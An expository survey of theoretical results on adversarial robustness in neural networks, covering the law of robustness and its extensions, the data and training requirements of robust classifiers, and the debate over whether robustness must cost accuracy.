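The law holds because a smooth function varies little on spread-out data. If the inputs resemble a high-dimensional Gaussian, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically differs from its average by only about L/√d. It can fit the noise in n labels only if these small variations happen to match the noise. For one fixed function, the probability of this is about e^(−nε²d/L²), ignoring constants. A family with p parameters behaves roughly like eᵖ different functions, so one of them is likely to fit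 the noise only if p is at least about nε²d/L². Solving for L gives the law, which is that L must be at least about ε√(nd/p).

The proof requires noisy labels, independent samples, spread-out data and parameters of limited size. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law for two-layer networks without limiting the weights, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activation functions. Each hidden unit puts a kink in the network's output, and kinks in different places can't cancel out. A function with Lipschitz constant L can't change its slope by more than 2L at a kink, so a small L limits every kink however large the weights are. Shmalo also describes a network with 2n hidden units that fits well-separated,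 high-dimensional data with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n, so the law's bound is close to the best possible in that setting.

The factor d depends on the data being spread out, an assumption also used in the sphere theorems. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes this assumption. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives the resulting bound for arbitrary data of limited size as about ε√(n/p), without d. One parameter per image is then enough to bring the square root down to 1. Photographs probably fall between these cases. If they varied in only 300 independent ways, a smooth fit to CIFAR-10 would take about 15 million parameters instead of 154 million.

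Peter relaxes several assumptions without losing the factor d. For data from several groups, such as classes of images, the bound depends on the groups' average concentration instead of the worst. The samples may also depend on one another, like successive states of a random process. But Peter's explicit constants make the law's guarantee weak at realistic sizes. For CIFAR-10 with p = n, even the most favourable values give a lower bound of about 0.055 rather than 55. Peter didn't try to optimize the constants, so the law is more useful for estimating how the required number of parameters grows than how many a particular network needs.

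The law also applies only to models that fit noise. A network that doesn't fit mislabelled images can be smooth with far fewer parameters, and memorized human mistakes seem to explain only a modest part of ordinary networks' vulnerability. Having enough parameters also doesn't guarantee smoothness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on random-features models, which train only the last layer of a network. By that work's measure of sensitivity, these models remain non-robust at every size, but another simplified kind of network reaches the law's limit once p is about nd.

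Because scores can be rescaled freely, their Lipschitz constant alone gives little information about distances to the boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves a version for the average distance to the decision boundary. It applies to a finite family of classifiers in which even the best one makes some errors on new data. If a classifier's training error is lower than that best classifier's error on new data by a fixed margin, its average distance to the boundary is at most a constant times √(p/(nd)), for large d. The quantity p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which is roughly the number of parameters, and must be at least n. With p = n, the bound shrinks like 1/√d, and keeping it from shrinking requires p of about nd.

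In von Berg and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had decision boundaries farther from the data, and this distance rose with test accuracy. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, a 2024 study of model size, found that networks with higher robust accuracy had lower estimated Lipschitz constants. Its upper estimates are products of the layers' constants, which can overstate the constant of the whole network, so von Berg and colleagues' distances are better evidence.

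### Whether training finds the robust solution

Gilmer and colleagues could test the effect of training separately from that of model size because they knew what a perfect solution looked like. They used a network with one hidden layer of units that square their input. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and the network makes no errors if every semi-axis is between 1 and 1.3 long.

The network met this condition after training on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. When it was trained on only a million points, most of the 500 axes violated the condition, although the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. The effects of axes that are too long and too short cancel out on a random point, but an attacker can move the point along the axes that violate the condition. The network therefore needed more data to be robust than to be accurate.

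Theory also suggests that robustness can take more data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* cites a 2018 proof that, for a mixture of Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, robustness to ℓ∞ changes requires at least on the order of √d times as many examples as ordinary accuracy.

Gilmer and colleagues then started the same network at a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss on new points fell, but the worst loss rose, and after 1,000 steps an attack could find errors again. The network was large enough to represent a robust solution, but ordinary training moved away from it because the average loss gives rare errors almost no weight.

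Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that also fit the data. Gal Vardi and colleagues (2022) and Spencer Frei and colleagues (2023) proved that in some settings this bias leads two-layer ReLU networks to non-robust solutions even though robust ones exist. Von Berg and colleagues cite more recent work in which gradient descent tends to produce classifiers with few connected decision regions, and they treat this as a sign of greater distance to the boundary. Having few regions is a weak sign of that, because Swaminathan and Akgün found no fragmentation in classifiers that are easy to attack.

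Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* that for some tasks, training a network of fixed size gives a classifier that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though a stable and accurate network exists. In their construction, the first entry of the input determines the label, which alternates between stripes with edges at, for example, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The second entry provides a shortcut, because it is zero for one class and a tiny number δ for the other.

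A small network can label all the data correctly from the second entry alone, but a change of about δ can erase the information in that entry. To stay correct under such changes, the network would have to switch its label at every stripe, and a ReLU network of fixed size can switch only a limited number of times along a line. Once the data have enough stripes, every network of that size misclassifies some inputs or nearly identical copies of them. Adversarial training can't fix this, and more data would only add thinner stripes.

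Bastounis and colleagues present this as a failure of training, but the theorem covers every network of the chosen size, including any that training would never find. The obstacle is therefore the network's size, and a larger network overcomes it. That network's guarantee is also very weak, because the distance within which it is certain to be stable shrinks with the fourth power of the amount of data. Ten times as much data makes that distance 10,000 times smaller. The stripes resemble the thin band on which randomized smoothing failed, and nothing suggests that the classes of photographs alternate in this way.

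Their second theorem shows that, for some training sets, a network that fits the data exists, but no algorithm can reliably compute its outputs if it can read the training inputs only to finite accuracy, even if it can choose that accuracy. Any algorithm, even a randomized one, fails on some of these sets with probability arbitrarily close to one half.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

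Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data and the best possible training. In their example, each input has one reliable entry and many weak ones. Suppose the first entry is 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the other 3,072 entries is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other.

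Each weak entry predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but their sum gives the right label 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can change every entry by 0.1 can shift each weak entry's mean to that of the other class, which lowers the sum's accuracy to 0.3%. A classifier that uses only the first entry keeps its 95% accuracy under this attack.

No classifier can have both advantages. To be right more than 95% of the time, it has to rely on the weak entries for some inputs where the first entry is wrong. The attacker can make ordinary inputs look exactly like those inputs. A classifier with a 1% error rate without an attack is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack.

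In Dohmatob's pairing argument, accuracy and robustness conflict because the classes are too close together. After a change of 0.1 per entry, a tenth of each class can be paired with inputs from the other class, so every classifier has an error rate of at least 5% under attack. The main counterevidence is from Yang and colleagues, who found that the images they studied are well separated at the usual attack limits. If that also holds for unseen images, the lower accuracy of robust image classifiers must come from the data, the network's size or the training method.

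Experiments on CIFAR-100 fit this reply, at least for small changes. Srinivas and colleagues combined low curvature with a slope penalty, which made a network much more accurate under attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

Smoothness does reduce accuracy when a classifier must withstand larger changes to an image, but more data and larger networks reduce the loss. Extra generated images raised both LipNeXt's ordinary and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and doubling the network's size raised both again. The two could not have risen together if the classes themselves forced a trade-off at this level.
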